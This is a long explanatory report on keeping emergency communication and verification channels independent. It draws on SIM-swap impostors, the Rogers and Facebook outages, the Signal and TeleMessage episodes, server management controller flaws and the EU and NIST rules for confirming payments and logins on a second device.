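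Calling people back on a known number stops an impostor who can only place calls. It fails after a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Both groups used SIM swaps, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found a lucrative criminal market for them. The board therefore urged organisations to stop relying on text messages and voice calls to confirm logins. Calling mobile numbers from a printed list has the same weakness.

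Suppose the furniture maker's intruder has taken over the engineer's number and can imitate the engineer's voice. The security manager dials the number on the printed list, and the intruder answers and asks for the link to the emergency chat. When the manager asks for the code word, the intruder claims to have forgotten it, which is plausible on a stressful morning. If the manager then asks for the engineer's start date instead, the intruder can read it from the personnel system. But if anyone who forgets the word must come in or wait for a colleague to visit them at home, the intruder gets no further. The colleague who visits finds the real engineer at home with a phone that has had no signal since breakfast.

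Code words can leak. Staff may store them in email, where these groups look for passwords, or say them on a call while an intruder listens unnoticed. It is safer to give each person a different word and replace it after use. With hardware keys, small devices that a user plugs in or taps to sign in, staff don't have to recognize each other, because an imitator without the device can't open the emergency chat. Microsoft and the FBI both recommend this type of login. Attackers usually get around it by having the login replaced. Scattered Spider's callers persuade help desks to transfer an employee's second login step to a device the group controls.

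The engineer also needs to verify the manager's identity. A manager following a good response plan might call to say that email is compromised and everyone must install a new app, but an attacker could make the same call. Scattered Spider already poses as IT staff on the phone to get employees to run remote access software. A text like Uber's raises the same doubt, because nothing in it proves that the company sent it. If responders install the emergency app before any incident, they can refuse every request to install one during an incident. They can also ask the caller for a code word.

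None of these checks stops a genuine employee whom the intruders have paid, because that employee has the right face, phone and code word. Microsoft found Lapsus$ advertising for employees of its targets who would, for a fee, hand over their credentials and approve the login prompt, or install software that let the group control a work computer. The company can limit the damage by keeping the call small and sharing the timing of a shutdown only with the people who will carry it out.

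## Outages that disabled the repair tools: Rogers 2022 and Facebook 2021

A company can lose its response channel without an intrusion. Early on Friday 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, changed a setting on some of its routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network. Within minutes, mobile, home and business customers across the country lost service. The engineers relied on the same services to phone each other and reach the routers they had to repair.

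The fullest account of the Rogers outage is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the CRTC, Canada's telecoms regulator. Xona made its own judgements, but most of its evidence came from Rogers, in written answers and meetings.

### One deleted filter

Rogers carried all its mobile and fixed traffic over a single core network. Distribution routers connected the core to the parts of the network that customers use. Routers send each other lists of routes, which are directions for reaching particular addresses. The distribution routers held the routes to the whole internet, and a filter kept them from passing that enormous list to the core.

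At 4:43 a.m. staff deleted the filter while tidying up the routers' settings. The distribution routers then sent the core routers more routes than their memory could hold, and by 4:58 the core had stopped carrying traffic. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and Xona concluded that such a limit could have prevented the outage.

The deletion was part of the sixth step in a seven-step upgrade. Rogers had rated the first step as high risk, but its scoring method gave credit for earlier successes, so after five successful steps it rated the sixth as low risk. Xona found that, because of the low rating, staff did not need laboratory tests or higher approval. In an August letter to the CRTC, Rogers (2022) insisted that testing and review had stayed at the highest level despite the rating. The letter describes a test of the network design and a review of the procedure,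 but neither is the same as trying the deletion on spare routers first.

### Locked out of the routers

Rogers' management network ran over its core network, so when the core failed, engineers working remotely could not connect to the management network. Neither the network operations centre nor other critical sites had a backup link from another provider, so staff had to travel. The first reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began, and Rogers sent others to distant sites to work on the routers by hand.

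The team took about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half of the outage. They then restored service gradually, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again. The outage lasted about 26 hours by Xona's count, ending at 7 a.m. on Saturday.

It is hard to say how many of those 14 hours a separate management network would have saved. With one, engineers could have read the failed routers' error logs much sooner. But Rogers had made several changes that night, and the team suspected two of them. The team also focused at first on the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. The engineer making the change that caused the outage had lost the connection at 4:43 a.m. and could not update the ticket that recorded the work. At 6 a.m. the company's technology chief warned rivals Bell and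 Telus to watch for cyberattacks, so Rogers had evidently not ruled one out.

A router can be set to undo a change by itself, without any channel to the engineer who made it, if the engineer loses the connection before confirming the change. Rogers had not switched this feature on, though Xona was unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers.

The outage also cut off Rogers's staff, who used the company's own mobile and internet services, so the incident team could not reach most of the people it needed to call. The incident manager opened a conference call 47 minutes after the deletion, but many of those who should have joined had no working line.

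Rogers had partly foreseen this. In 2015 it agreed with Bell and Telus to exchange SIM cards so that each company's staff could switch to a rival's network in an emergency. In a July letter to the CRTC, Rogers (2022) said these cards let employees talk to each other in the early hours. Xona found that there were too few cards and that Rogers sent more to its remote sites only about five hours into the outage. Both accounts are consistent with the cards having worked for the few people who already had them.

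Modest backups limited the disruption at some of Rogers's own radio stations. Three stations in Kitchener were off the air for 19 minutes, until staff switched to a backup system that was already in place and used a different internet connection. A station in London, Ontario, played recorded programmes from an MP3 player at the foot of its transmitter until engineers found another connection in the early afternoon. Stations in Whistler were silent for about 22 hours. The stations had different equipment, so their backups may not explain all of the difference.

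### Twelve million customers and the emergency number

More than 12 million customers lost service. Among them were hospitals, governments and Interac, which runs a payment network used across Canada.

The Rogers outage disrupted calls to 911, the emergency number. If a mobile phone finds no signal from its own company, it will normally place a 911 call through any network in range. But Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting after the core network behind them had failed, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers and never searched for Bell or Telus. More callers might have got through if the masts had also stopped transmitting.

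According to Rogers's August letter, its mobile customers completed roughly 60% as many 911 calls as on an average day. The share of attempted calls that got through may have been lower, because people who fail to reach 911 usually dial again, and Rogers told Xona that some customers call 911 during an outage to test their phones. Some calls went over older parts of the Rogers network that worked on and off, and others over a rival's network.

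Rogers could have told customers to stay on the line for up to a minute while the phone searched for another network, but it didn't. It later planned to put this advice on its website. The CRTC pointed out that subscribers without internet could not read it there, and asked about printed cards or instructions stored on the phone. Rogers replied that it was considering an annual text message and a note in the booklet that customers receive.

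Bell and Telus offered help, but Rogers could not move customers onto their networks without its own subscriber databases, which the outage had cut off as well. Rogers also doubted that any rival could absorb more than 10 million extra users at once.

Rogers did not tell the companies that run the 911 networks about the outage until 8:39 a.m., nearly four hours after the deletion, and posted its first message to customers on Twitter 15 minutes later. Among other improvements, it promised to give its crisis team a way into social media accounts whose second login step depended on a device on the Rogers network. Pelmorex, which distributes emergency alerts in Canada, learned of the outage from news reports and contacted Rogers itself. Four alerts in Saskatchewan, including one about a dangerous person, never reached phones on the Rogers network.

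### Facebook's second network

Rogers had no independent way into its routers. Facebook had built an out-of-band network and lost it anyway.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that checks such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, according to the company's post, quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

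The loss of the backbone then disabled address lookup. When someone opens facebook.com, their computer gets the numeric address from a DNS server. The sites housing Facebook's DNS servers stopped announcing their routes to the rest of the internet if they detected a fault in their own connections. This precaution is sensible when one site has a fault, because users' requests then go to another. With the whole backbone down, every site detected a fault and withdrew its routes. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them (Facebook, 2021).

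Outside observers saw the lookup failure first. Cloudflare, which runs a large network itself, traced the failure to the backbone change in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. In its first public explanation, quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), Facebook also attributed the outage to configuration changes on its backbone routers.

Facebook's engineers could not access the data centres in the normal way because the networks there were down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The out-of-band network was down too, so the company sent engineers to the data centres.

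Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that staff were also locked out of their offices and could not use the company's own security login. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, adds that engineers could not get into data centre buildings to fix the fault. A recovery plan that relies on sending someone to the site works only if that person can get in. If an electronic lock has to check each badge with a server elsewhere, the site needs a metal key and a guard with a printed list of names.

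A participant on the mailing list of NANOG, a forum for network engineers, read Facebook's post and asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the second network. That is plausible. If administrators' computers look up the management equipment by name, they may be unable to reach it when DNS is down, even if the equipment is working. A printed list of numeric addresses would solve this problem, but it would not help if the second network's traffic also crossed the backbone.

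Facebook's outage lasted about seven hours, far less than Rogers's. The comparison does not show how much a second network helps, because the companies and their faults were too different and Facebook's second network was down when its engineers needed it.

### How much a shared cause matters

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is an event that disables several supposedly separate parts. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much such events matter.

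Suppose a company has two paths to its routers, and each is down with probability p. A share b of each path's failures comes from causes that disable both. (Engineers write this share as the Greek letter beta.) The company can lose both paths in two ways. A shared cause strikes, with probability bp. Or each path fails for a reason of its own, which has probability (1 − b)p for one path and, because the reasons are unrelated, that number squared for both. Ignoring the tiny overlap, the chance that both are down is about:

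bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 0.01, each path is down for about 88 hours a year. With no shared causes, the probability that both are down at once would be 0.0001. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, shared failures contribute 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times as high, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from shared causes.

| Share of failures common to both paths (b) | Chance that both are down | Hours a year |
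|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 88 |

A repair path matters only when the main path is down, so the more useful figure is the chance that the repair path is also down at that moment. With b at 0.1, this is about 11%, compared with 1% if the paths were independent. At Rogers it was 100% for any failure of the core, because the management network ran over the core.

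With these numbers, removing shared causes of failure helps more than improving the equipment. Halving each path's own failures lowers the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00102, while halving the shared causes lowers it to 0.00058. A third path exposed to the same shared causes barely helps, because the first term stays at 0.001 however many paths the company adds. Checking whether the second path uses the main network's DNS is likely to help more than buying a better router for it.

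The model's weak part is the choice of b, because total outages are too rare for any company to measure the share from its own records. The 0.1 here is only an illustration. The model also treats p as fixed, although losing the repair path makes an outage longer. Rogers's core stayed down as long as it did partly because nobody could reach it, so a realistic estimate for a network like that would be worse than the formula gives.

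Outsiders often can't see what two suppliers share. In 2025 a Bell outage of nearly two hours cut off internet and mobile service for hundreds of thousands of customers in Ontario and Quebec, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. Bell blamed a technical issue after an update that affected some of its routers, so the trigger resembled Rogers's, but Bell restored service in less time than Rogers's first engineers took to reach their operations centre. CJME didn't mention any loss of repair tools at Bell, but it reported that some Telus customers lost service too. A business that used Bell in the office and kept Telus phones for emergencies might have lost both.

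### What Rogers and the regulator did next

Rogers fixed the direct causes fairly quickly. By the time of Xona's report, it had limited the routes its routers accept, built a management network with its own equipment, and bought links from other providers for the operations centre and other critical sites. Everyone on the incident response and crisis teams had a SIM card from another company. Xona judged the measures satisfactory but wanted broader drills, because Rogers had held exercises before 2022 without noticing that its staff had no backup way to communicate.

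Rogers's largest promise was to split the core into one for mobile service and one for fixed lines, so that a single fault could not stop both. This work was unfinished when Xona wrote its report. The CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to Howard Slawner (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2025), sent that December, notes that work on the core would continue in 2026 and asks for a progress report by 10 July that year. The CRTC's *General Information*, its public record of the case, shows that Rogers replied on that date. Rogers repeated in its reply that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations, but these did not include splitting the core, which was Rogers's own idea.

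At the government's request, twelve large providers signed a voluntary agreement in September 2022 covering emergency roaming onto each other's networks, mutual help and public notices. Xona doubted that rivals could have carried all of Rogers's customers, and it recommended testing the scenario that had occurred, in which the masts worked but the core network was down.

Binding rules took longer. The CRTC's *Mandatory notification and reporting of major telecommunications service outages* (2025) requires providers, from 4 November 2025, to notify the authorities of major outages and report the causes afterwards. An outage of ordinary phone or internet service generally counts as major if it lasts at least 30 minutes and the number of users multiplied by the minutes lost is at least 600,000. For example, an outage that left 10,000 people without service for an hour would qualify. Cartt.ca,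 a trade news site, reports that providers must tell 911 call centres within 30 minutes of learning of an outage that affects 911 service.

A provider whose own network is down can meet that deadline only by using someone else's network, so the rule gives providers a reason to keep a separate channel, although it doesn't mention one. Several providers applied in October 2025 to have the decision changed. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to the Distribution List* (2026) combined their application with a similar one from the satellite company Telesat.

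Four years after the outage, the CRTC had not decided whether providers must also build their networks differently. It opened a consultation on this in September 2025, and its *Staff Letter addressed to the Distribution List* (2026) was still dealing with the deadline for reply comments in late July. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026), which speaks for the industry, wants flexible rules that specify outcomes. It points to Britain's regulator, Ofcom, which accepts that different technical designs can be resilient enough. That argument is reasonable, but a flexible rule can still be strict. The CRTC could require companies to prove in a yearly test that their engineers can reach every core router while the core is down, and let each company choose its own design.

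### What separation costs

Rogers estimated the cost of splitting its core at C$261 million, or about C$22 for each customer who lost service. The estimate covers equipment and construction but not the yearly cost of running two cores. Rogers also announced more than C$10 billion of network investment over three years, which Xona considered largely unrelated to the outage.

For comparison, Rogers credited customers with five days of fees, worth around C$150 million. If the credits were an outage's only cost, the split would have to prevent two such outages to pay for itself. That calculation leaves out the emergency calls that failed, the customers who might switch to a rival after a second total outage, and the harm to customers, which Rogers said it could not calculate.

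Xona did not treat the shared core as a design flaw. Many large operators use one, and a second core adds equipment and complexity. Separate cores also protect only against faults confined to one of them. If engineers made the same bad change to both on the same night, both would fail, so some of the benefit depends on a rule that the cores be changed on different nights, which costs almost nothing.

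Splitting the core keeps half the customers connected during a failure. A management network that lets engineers in to repair whatever has failed is a separate expense, and Rogers has not published its price. It should be much lower than the price of splitting the core, because management traffic needs far less capacity than millions of customers watching video, but the links still have to reach every important site in a very large country.

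Full physical separation, the most expensive design in the NSA's guidance, is therefore easiest to justify for the equipment that everything else depends on. For Rogers, that equipment was the core and distribution routers and the operations centre. Xona also suggested adding satellite links at the most strategic sites. A company that can't afford its own cables can connect a few critical devices through another provider's internet service. Rogers has now done roughly this with links to its routers' consoles.

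The cheapest measures come first. Rogers could have had a limit on accepted routes, a laboratory test and a few hundred more SIM cards for a tiny fraction of C$261 million. Xona thought careful handling of changes would do the most to prevent a repeat. Such care would not have helped Facebook, whose safeguard against bad commands had a bug. Its engineers needed a way in that did not depend on the backbone, the DNS servers or the door locks.

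## Faults of separate channels: Signal, TeleMessage and server controllers

A channel that doesn't depend on the main system lacks that system's safeguards. Normally, only current staff can use a company's email, the mail server keeps copies for the lawyers, and security software monitors the servers. Whoever sets up a separate channel has to provide these safeguards again, and in 2025 several US officials and suppliers had not done so.

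### A journalist in the planning group

On 15 March 2025, US forces attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Mike Waltz, then the president's national security adviser, had set up a group on the encrypted messaging app Signal so that senior officials could coordinate. It had 19 members, including the vice president and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Waltz had also added the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*, Jeffrey Goldberg, by mistake.

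This was a planning chat. No system had failed and nobody in the group was responding to an incident, so the case can't show whether out-of-band response works. But as with many emergency channels, busy people had set the group up quickly on a commercial app.

About two hours before the first strikes, Hegseth posted the types of aircraft and when they would take off and attack. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that some of this matched an email that military commanders had classified as secret. Hegseth replied in writing that the details did not need classification, and the office accepted that a defense secretary has the authority to decide this. It still concluded that he had broken a department rule against using a personal phone for official business and an unapproved app for nonpublic information. It also found that the message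 put pilots and the mission at risk, because the Houthis could have moved people and equipment if they had seen it. Hegseth denied that the details would have endangered anyone. According to Defense One (2025), his spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", even though it found that Hegseth had broken the rule.

Signal's encryption worked. It lets only group members' devices read messages, and Waltz had added Goldberg to the group. The app also displays a notice when someone joins or leaves. Screenshots from Hegseth's phone show "Jeff Goldberg left the group" soon after the strikes, but nobody comments on it in the surviving messages. In the next one, sent nine days later, someone remarks that the chat has gone quiet.

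Adding someone to a Signal group takes seconds, which helps when a team needs a database specialist at three in the morning. A second person comparing the members with an approved list would probably have caught Waltz's mistake in adding Goldberg. For 19 names, this takes a couple of minutes. Someone should repeat the check whenever a new name appears, before anyone posts anything sensitive. The standard safeguard of letting only one or two people add members wouldn't have helped, because Waltz ran the group. A check against impostors on calls wouldn't have helped either, since Goldberg wasn't impersonating anyone.

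### Messages that deleted themselves

US law lets officials create government records on a private messaging account only if they copy or forward them to an official account within 20 days. In the Signal group, messages at first disappeared after a week. On the day of the strikes, after Hegseth had posted the attack times, Waltz extended the period to four weeks. After *The Atlantic* published its first article about the chat, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cut the period to eight hours.

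By the time Defense Department staff took screenshots of Hegseth's phone on 27 March, the messages giving the attack times had disappeared. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that Hegseth and his office had broken the record-keeping law. A department lawyer blamed Hegseth's work and travel schedule but supplied no documents to support this. For a full transcript, the investigators had to rely on the one published by *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake.

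An incident team has to keep its messages too, so it should turn off automatic deletion at the start.

The department does allow outside apps when their use meets an emergency or other critical mission need and serves the government's interest, and when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable. A team with an intruder in its email could plausibly meet these conditions. Hegseth would have had difficulty meeting the last condition, because he spent the day in a secure room with several official channels.

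Even a team that qualifies may not know whom to ask for approval. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) explains that the rule lets the heads of the department's components approve outside apps but gives no procedure for doing so. A 2023 memo reserved final approval for the department's chief information security officer, but the March 2025 version of the rule left out that requirement. The department's technology office agreed that people were confused. The response plan should therefore include permission obtained before an incident.

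The 20-day deadline is a problem for an agency whose email an intruder may be reading, because forwarding the responders' chat to their official accounts would show the intruder what they had kept out of email. If the agency cleans its mail system within 20 days, the responders can wait until then to forward the chat. But an investigation as long as the one into SolarWinds could run past the deadline, and the agency would then need official accounts on a clean system to receive the copies.

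### TeleMessage's archive

On 30 April 2025 a Reuters photograph showed Waltz checking messages at a cabinet meeting. The app looked like Signal but was a modified version made by TeleMessage, an Israeli company that adapts popular messaging apps for customers who have to keep records. Nobody has disclosed whether Waltz was already using it in March.

With ordinary Signal, the sender's phone encrypts a message and the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the server in between can't read it. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs*, examined the code of TeleMessage's Android app and found that the app put a decrypted copy of each message in a queue on the phone, then sent that copy to TeleMessage's archive server. The server passed it on to wherever the customer kept its records. Customers who used Microsoft's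 storage collected their messages once a day, so the copies waited on the server until then.

An intruder no longer needed one of the phones in a conversation to steal its messages, because they also went to an archive server that received messages from many organisations. TeleMessage had advertised encryption all the way from the phone to the customer's archive, but NIST's *CVE-2025-47729*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that the server held readable copies. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, an executive at Smarsh, TeleMessage's owner, had told the *New York Times*, "We do not de-encrypt". That could be literally true of the server, because the phone had already decrypted the messages, but anyone who broke into the server could still read them.

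In early May, a hacker broke into TeleMessage's archive server. Lee explains in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that anyone who opened a certain page on the server could download a copy of its working memory, which included readable chats. According to Lawfare, the hacker also found usernames and passwords there and used them to log in to TeleMessage's control panel. The hacker said the process took 15 to 20 minutes.

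404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* reported that the hacker had not obtained messages from Waltz or other cabinet members. Reuters' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data* (2025) identified more than 60 government users, including disaster responders and members of the Secret Service, in leaked data covering about a day. Reuters found nothing clearly sensitive in the messages it reviewed, though some seemed to concern senior officials' travel. Jake Williams, a former NSA specialist, told Reuters that a record of who had talked to whom, and when, was itself valuable to foreign spies. An intruder could use a similar record of a response team's conversations to learn who the investigators are and when they began to suspect something.

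TeleMessage then suspended the service on 5 May, so a team that depended on the app for emergencies would have needed another channel. Reuters reported that, about a week later, CISA advised users to stop using the product unless Smarsh told them how to reduce the risk.

Lee points out that a person using ordinary Signal can't tell when someone else in the conversation is using TeleMessage's version. If one member uses the archiving app, it sends everyone's messages to the archive, including those of people who chose Signal for its encryption. A response team should agree on which app to use as well as who is in the group.

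An organisation that has to produce its messages later must keep copies it can read. The usual solution is to encrypt the archive copy on the phone so that only the organisation can decrypt it, and the supplier that carries it can't. The organisation's own archive remains a target, and the records are lost if the organisation loses the decryption key. A team of seven probably doesn't need an archiving service. One member can export the chat each evening to an encrypted drive and lock the drive in a safe, and a colleague can check that the export is complete.

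### The small computer inside the server

Some separate channels carry commands to machines instead of messages to people. Many servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It is usually part of the server's main circuit board and monitors things such as temperature, voltage and fan speed, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*. It runs separately from the server's operating system, and administrators can use it to manage the server remotely even when it is shut down (CISA (2023)). For example, an administrator can restart a crashed server in another city without sending anyone there.

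In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to server manufacturers. MegaRAC can accept commands without a password when they come from the server it is built into. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes how a remote attacker could disguise a command as one of these and gain full administrative control. Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium says this was the first flaw in a server controller to be listed.

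The features that make the controller useful in an emergency also help an intruder. It works when the operating system is dead, and it has access to all of the server's hardware. Antivirus software runs inside the operating system, so it can't detect what happens in the controller. According to Eclypsium, an intruder with control of it could install ransomware, reboot the server endlessly or damage it with excess voltage, among other things. Eclypsium sells tools that look for such problems, so it has an interest in alarming people, but CISA's listing independently confirms that attackers were using this flaw.

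Controllers also complicate recovery from a break-in. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious controller software could remain on a rented cloud server when it passed from one customer to the next. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove it. A team that rebuilds a compromised login server without checking the controller may therefore be putting its new passwords on a machine the intruder still controls.

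A separate management network gives limited protection. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports about 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers reachable from the internet. The company rated the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10 for controllers exposed this way and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network. The small difference makes sense, because isolation reduces the number of people who can try the attack but not what a successful attacker can do.

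An attacker who takes over one controller may be able to send commands to every other controller on the same part of the management network. An organisation can limit this by dividing that network into sections and stopping controllers from contacting each other. Buying servers from two manufacturers gives only weak protection, because both may use the same AMI software without the buyer realising it. Eclypsium says the flaw in that software affects more than a dozen manufacturers.

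### Rare use

Administrators may go months without needing a server's controller, so an old password or a missing update can go unnoticed. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, said in 2023 that organisations frequently overlook the defences for these controllers. New servers usually arrive with outdated software, according to Eclypsium. Fixing the AMI flaw also meant taking equipment out of service, which gave administrators a reason to delay.

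People also abandon official fallbacks that don't work when needed. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, some parts of the Defense Department had not fully tested whether their systems could support mass home working. Its Office of Inspector General found that some staff turned to unauthorised video apps and their own laptops. At a base in Romania that handled military supplies for Ukraine, US Air Force personnel sent official information from personal devices, partly because their command had not given them the equipment they needed.

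The standard reply is to maintain and rehearse the channel on a schedule, with a named person responsible for it. Using the channel for everyday work would expose faults sooner. This is reasonable for controllers, because administrators can do some routine maintenance through them and will notice when a login fails. It is riskier for an emergency chat. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that Hegseth had also used Signal groups to arrange meetings and answer press inquiries. A chat in daily use gathers extra members and old messages, and an intruder who reads about it in someone's email knows where to look next. Scheduled drills would show whether the accounts still work without requiring people to use the chat every day.

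Training alone probably won't keep staff off unapproved apps. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven of its earlier reports on the subject and found that 22 of their 48 recommendations were still open in September 2025. It asked the department to provide an official tool that is easy to use, works on phones and with people outside the department, protects information and keeps records. The department's technology office partly agreed and described its existing tools, but acknowledged that they did not fully meet military commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with allied forces. An officer who has to reach an ally quickly therefore still has a reason to use WhatsApp.

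## Confirming a payment on a second device

A team responding to a network intrusion has to confirm only a few drastic orders in a morning, so it can phone the chief executive about each one. A bank has to confirm its customers' payments all day, and many come from home computers that nobody maintains. Banking has therefore developed the most detailed rules for confirming a person's decision when their computer may be compromised.

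Suppose a customer wants to send 100 euros to a friend and logs in to the bank on a laptop infected with malware. The customer types the friend's name and account number, and the malware replaces them with a criminal's before the order leaves the laptop. The bank sends back a confirmation page with the criminal's details, but the malware changes the page to show the friend's, and the customer clicks "yes". The bank now has a confirmed order from a customer who logged in correctly, and the customer has seen nothing wrong.

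The bank asked for confirmation in-band, through the same laptop that had altered the order. A longer password wouldn't have helped, because the malware did nothing until the customer had logged in. Nor would encrypting the connection, because the malware worked inside the laptop, where it could read the order.

### Why a password can't protect the order

Asking for the password again with every payment would not stop the laptop from changing the order. When the customer types the password and an order to pay the friend, the laptop sends the bank the password and an order to pay the criminal. If the bank replies with a question about the payment to the criminal, the laptop rewrites it as a question about the payment to the friend.

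When malware on a customer's laptop redirects a payment to a criminal, the bank receives what looks exactly like a genuine request to pay the criminal, while the customer sees what looks exactly like a normal payment. No extra security question can expose the fraud if it travels through the same laptop, because the malware can copy the answer, whether that is a second password or the name of a first pet.

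The password is the same for every order, but the bank needs a code that depends on both a secret and the order, so that a code for order m is invalid for a different order m′. Computers can easily calculate such a code, called a message authentication code. People can't do this in their heads, so they need a machine other than the laptop.

### Which arrangements work

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out exactly what help is enough for a person to communicate securely with a server. Their model contains a person, a distant server, a computer that the attacker controls completely, and a trustworthy device, which can be as simple as a sheet of printed codes. The person can remember, compare and combine messages and make up random ones, but can't do cryptography. The person has no direct link to the server,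 and the attacker can read and change anything that passes through the computer.

A procedure can assure the server that an order of the person's own choosing is genuine if and only if four conditions hold. There must be a route from the person to the server, though it may run through the compromised computer. The person and the device must be able to communicate directly in at least one direction, for instance by the person reading the device's screen. Information must be able to enter the device, and it must be able to leave. Basin and colleagues proved by hand that no procedure works if any condition fails, and checked procedures for the remaining cases with Tamarin, a program that verifies security protocols.

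Key-ring devices that display a new six-digit number every minute fail the condition about information entering the device. They receive no details of the payment order, so malware can attach their numbers to any payment. The table applies the results to some familiar arrangements.

| What the customer has besides the infected computer | Can the bank trust an order the customer makes up? | Can the order stay secret from the computer? |
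|---|---|---|
| Only a password | No | No |
| A gadget that shows codes but takes no input | No | No |
| A device that gets the order from the computer and displays it with a code | Yes | No |
| A device on which the customer types the order, and which encrypts it for the bank | Yes | Yes |
| A printed sheet of codes | Only orders agreed in advance | Only orders agreed in advance |

In the third arrangement, the malware can't redirect a payment without the customer's help, even though the infected laptop carries everything. The customer types the order into the laptop, which passes it to the device. The device displays the order and a code calculated from the order and a key it shares with the bank. If the displayed payment is right, the customer types the code into the laptop, which sends the order and code to the bank. The bank repeats the calculation to check the code. If the laptop gave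 the device m′, the customer sees the criminal's name and stops. If it gave the device m and then sends the bank m′, the code doesn't match. The malware can still read or block the payment.

Codes on paper work when the user is choosing from a fixed list. In one voting scheme the paper describes, each voter receives a sheet with a different random code for each candidate. The computer sees the code the voter types but doesn't know the codes for the other candidates, so it can't switch the vote. A customer and a bank could similarly agree on a secret number that means "pay this month's rent". But spelling out a new 20-digit account number would take a separate code for each of the ten possible digits in each position, or 200 codes for one payment. Basin and colleagues accept that this works in theory but consider it unrealistic for nearly everyone.

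The proof assumes that the device follows the protocol and that the person always checks the payment it shows against the one they intended, but banks can't assume either.

### Linking the code to the payment

The EU's rules on strong customer authentication have applied since September 2019, according to the European Commission (2023). Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank has to check at least two elements, drawn from something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) and is (such as a fingerprint). The check produces an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. After no more than five failed attempts in a row, the bank has to block further attempts, at least temporarily.

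None of this would stop the malware from changing the payee. For online payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either must invalidate the code. The bank must also tell the payer the amount and the payee, and protect the information it displays from tampering at every stage.

Suppose the bank in the example sends the confirmation to an app on the customer's phone. If the malware replaces the payee after the phone has produced a code for the payment to the friend, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. If the malware replaces the payee at the start, as it did here, the bank sends the criminal's details to the phone and the code matches the criminal's account. The customer can then stop the fraud only by noticing the wrong name on the phone's screen. A bank that linked its codes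 properly but displayed the payment only on the laptop would not stop this fraud.

The customer also needs a reliable copy of the account number to compare with the one on the phone. If the friend emailed the number and the customer opened the email on the infected laptop, the malware could have changed the number. The customer would then copy the criminal's number, see the same number on the phone and approve the payment. A company paying a new supplier should therefore check the number by calling someone it already knows at that supplier.

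The link between the code and the payment is weaker for batches. When a company approves its payroll as a batch, the regulation's wording requires the code to be tied to the total and the list of payees. Malware could therefore move money from one employee to another without changing either. The company can guard against this by choosing a system that also ties the code to each amount.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces, mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions. The regulation requires the authentication elements to be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't make the others unreliable. A bank that lets customers reset their password with only a text message would struggle to meet this requirement, because a thief with the phone could reset the password too.

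### What NIST accepts as a second channel

American guidance deals mainly with logins. When a user confirms a login on a second device, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require them to transfer a random secret, usually a six-digit code, between that device and the login page. The user either types a code received on the phone into the laptop, or types or scans a code shown on the laptop into the phone.

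NIST no longer accepts a third method, in which the user compares the secrets on the two screens and taps "approve" on the phone, because people tended to approve without comparing. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests, as the person who broke into Uber did in 2022. Letting the user pick the right number from a short list isn't enough either, because a user who isn't looking at the login page may guess correctly.

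Email is excluded because a password alone may be enough to open the mailbox, an intruder may intercept the message in transit or at a mail server, and an attacker who tampers with DNS may redirect it. If someone uses the same password for the mailbox and the account, an emailed code adds almost no protection.

NIST allows phone calls and text messages as a second channel but classes them as "restricted". It requires approved encryption on other second channels but exempts the phone network. Because of SIM swaps, services should check for warning signs, such as a recently changed SIM card, before sending a code. They also have to offer another method, partly because some users live where mobile coverage is poor. NIST may change the restriction as threats change.

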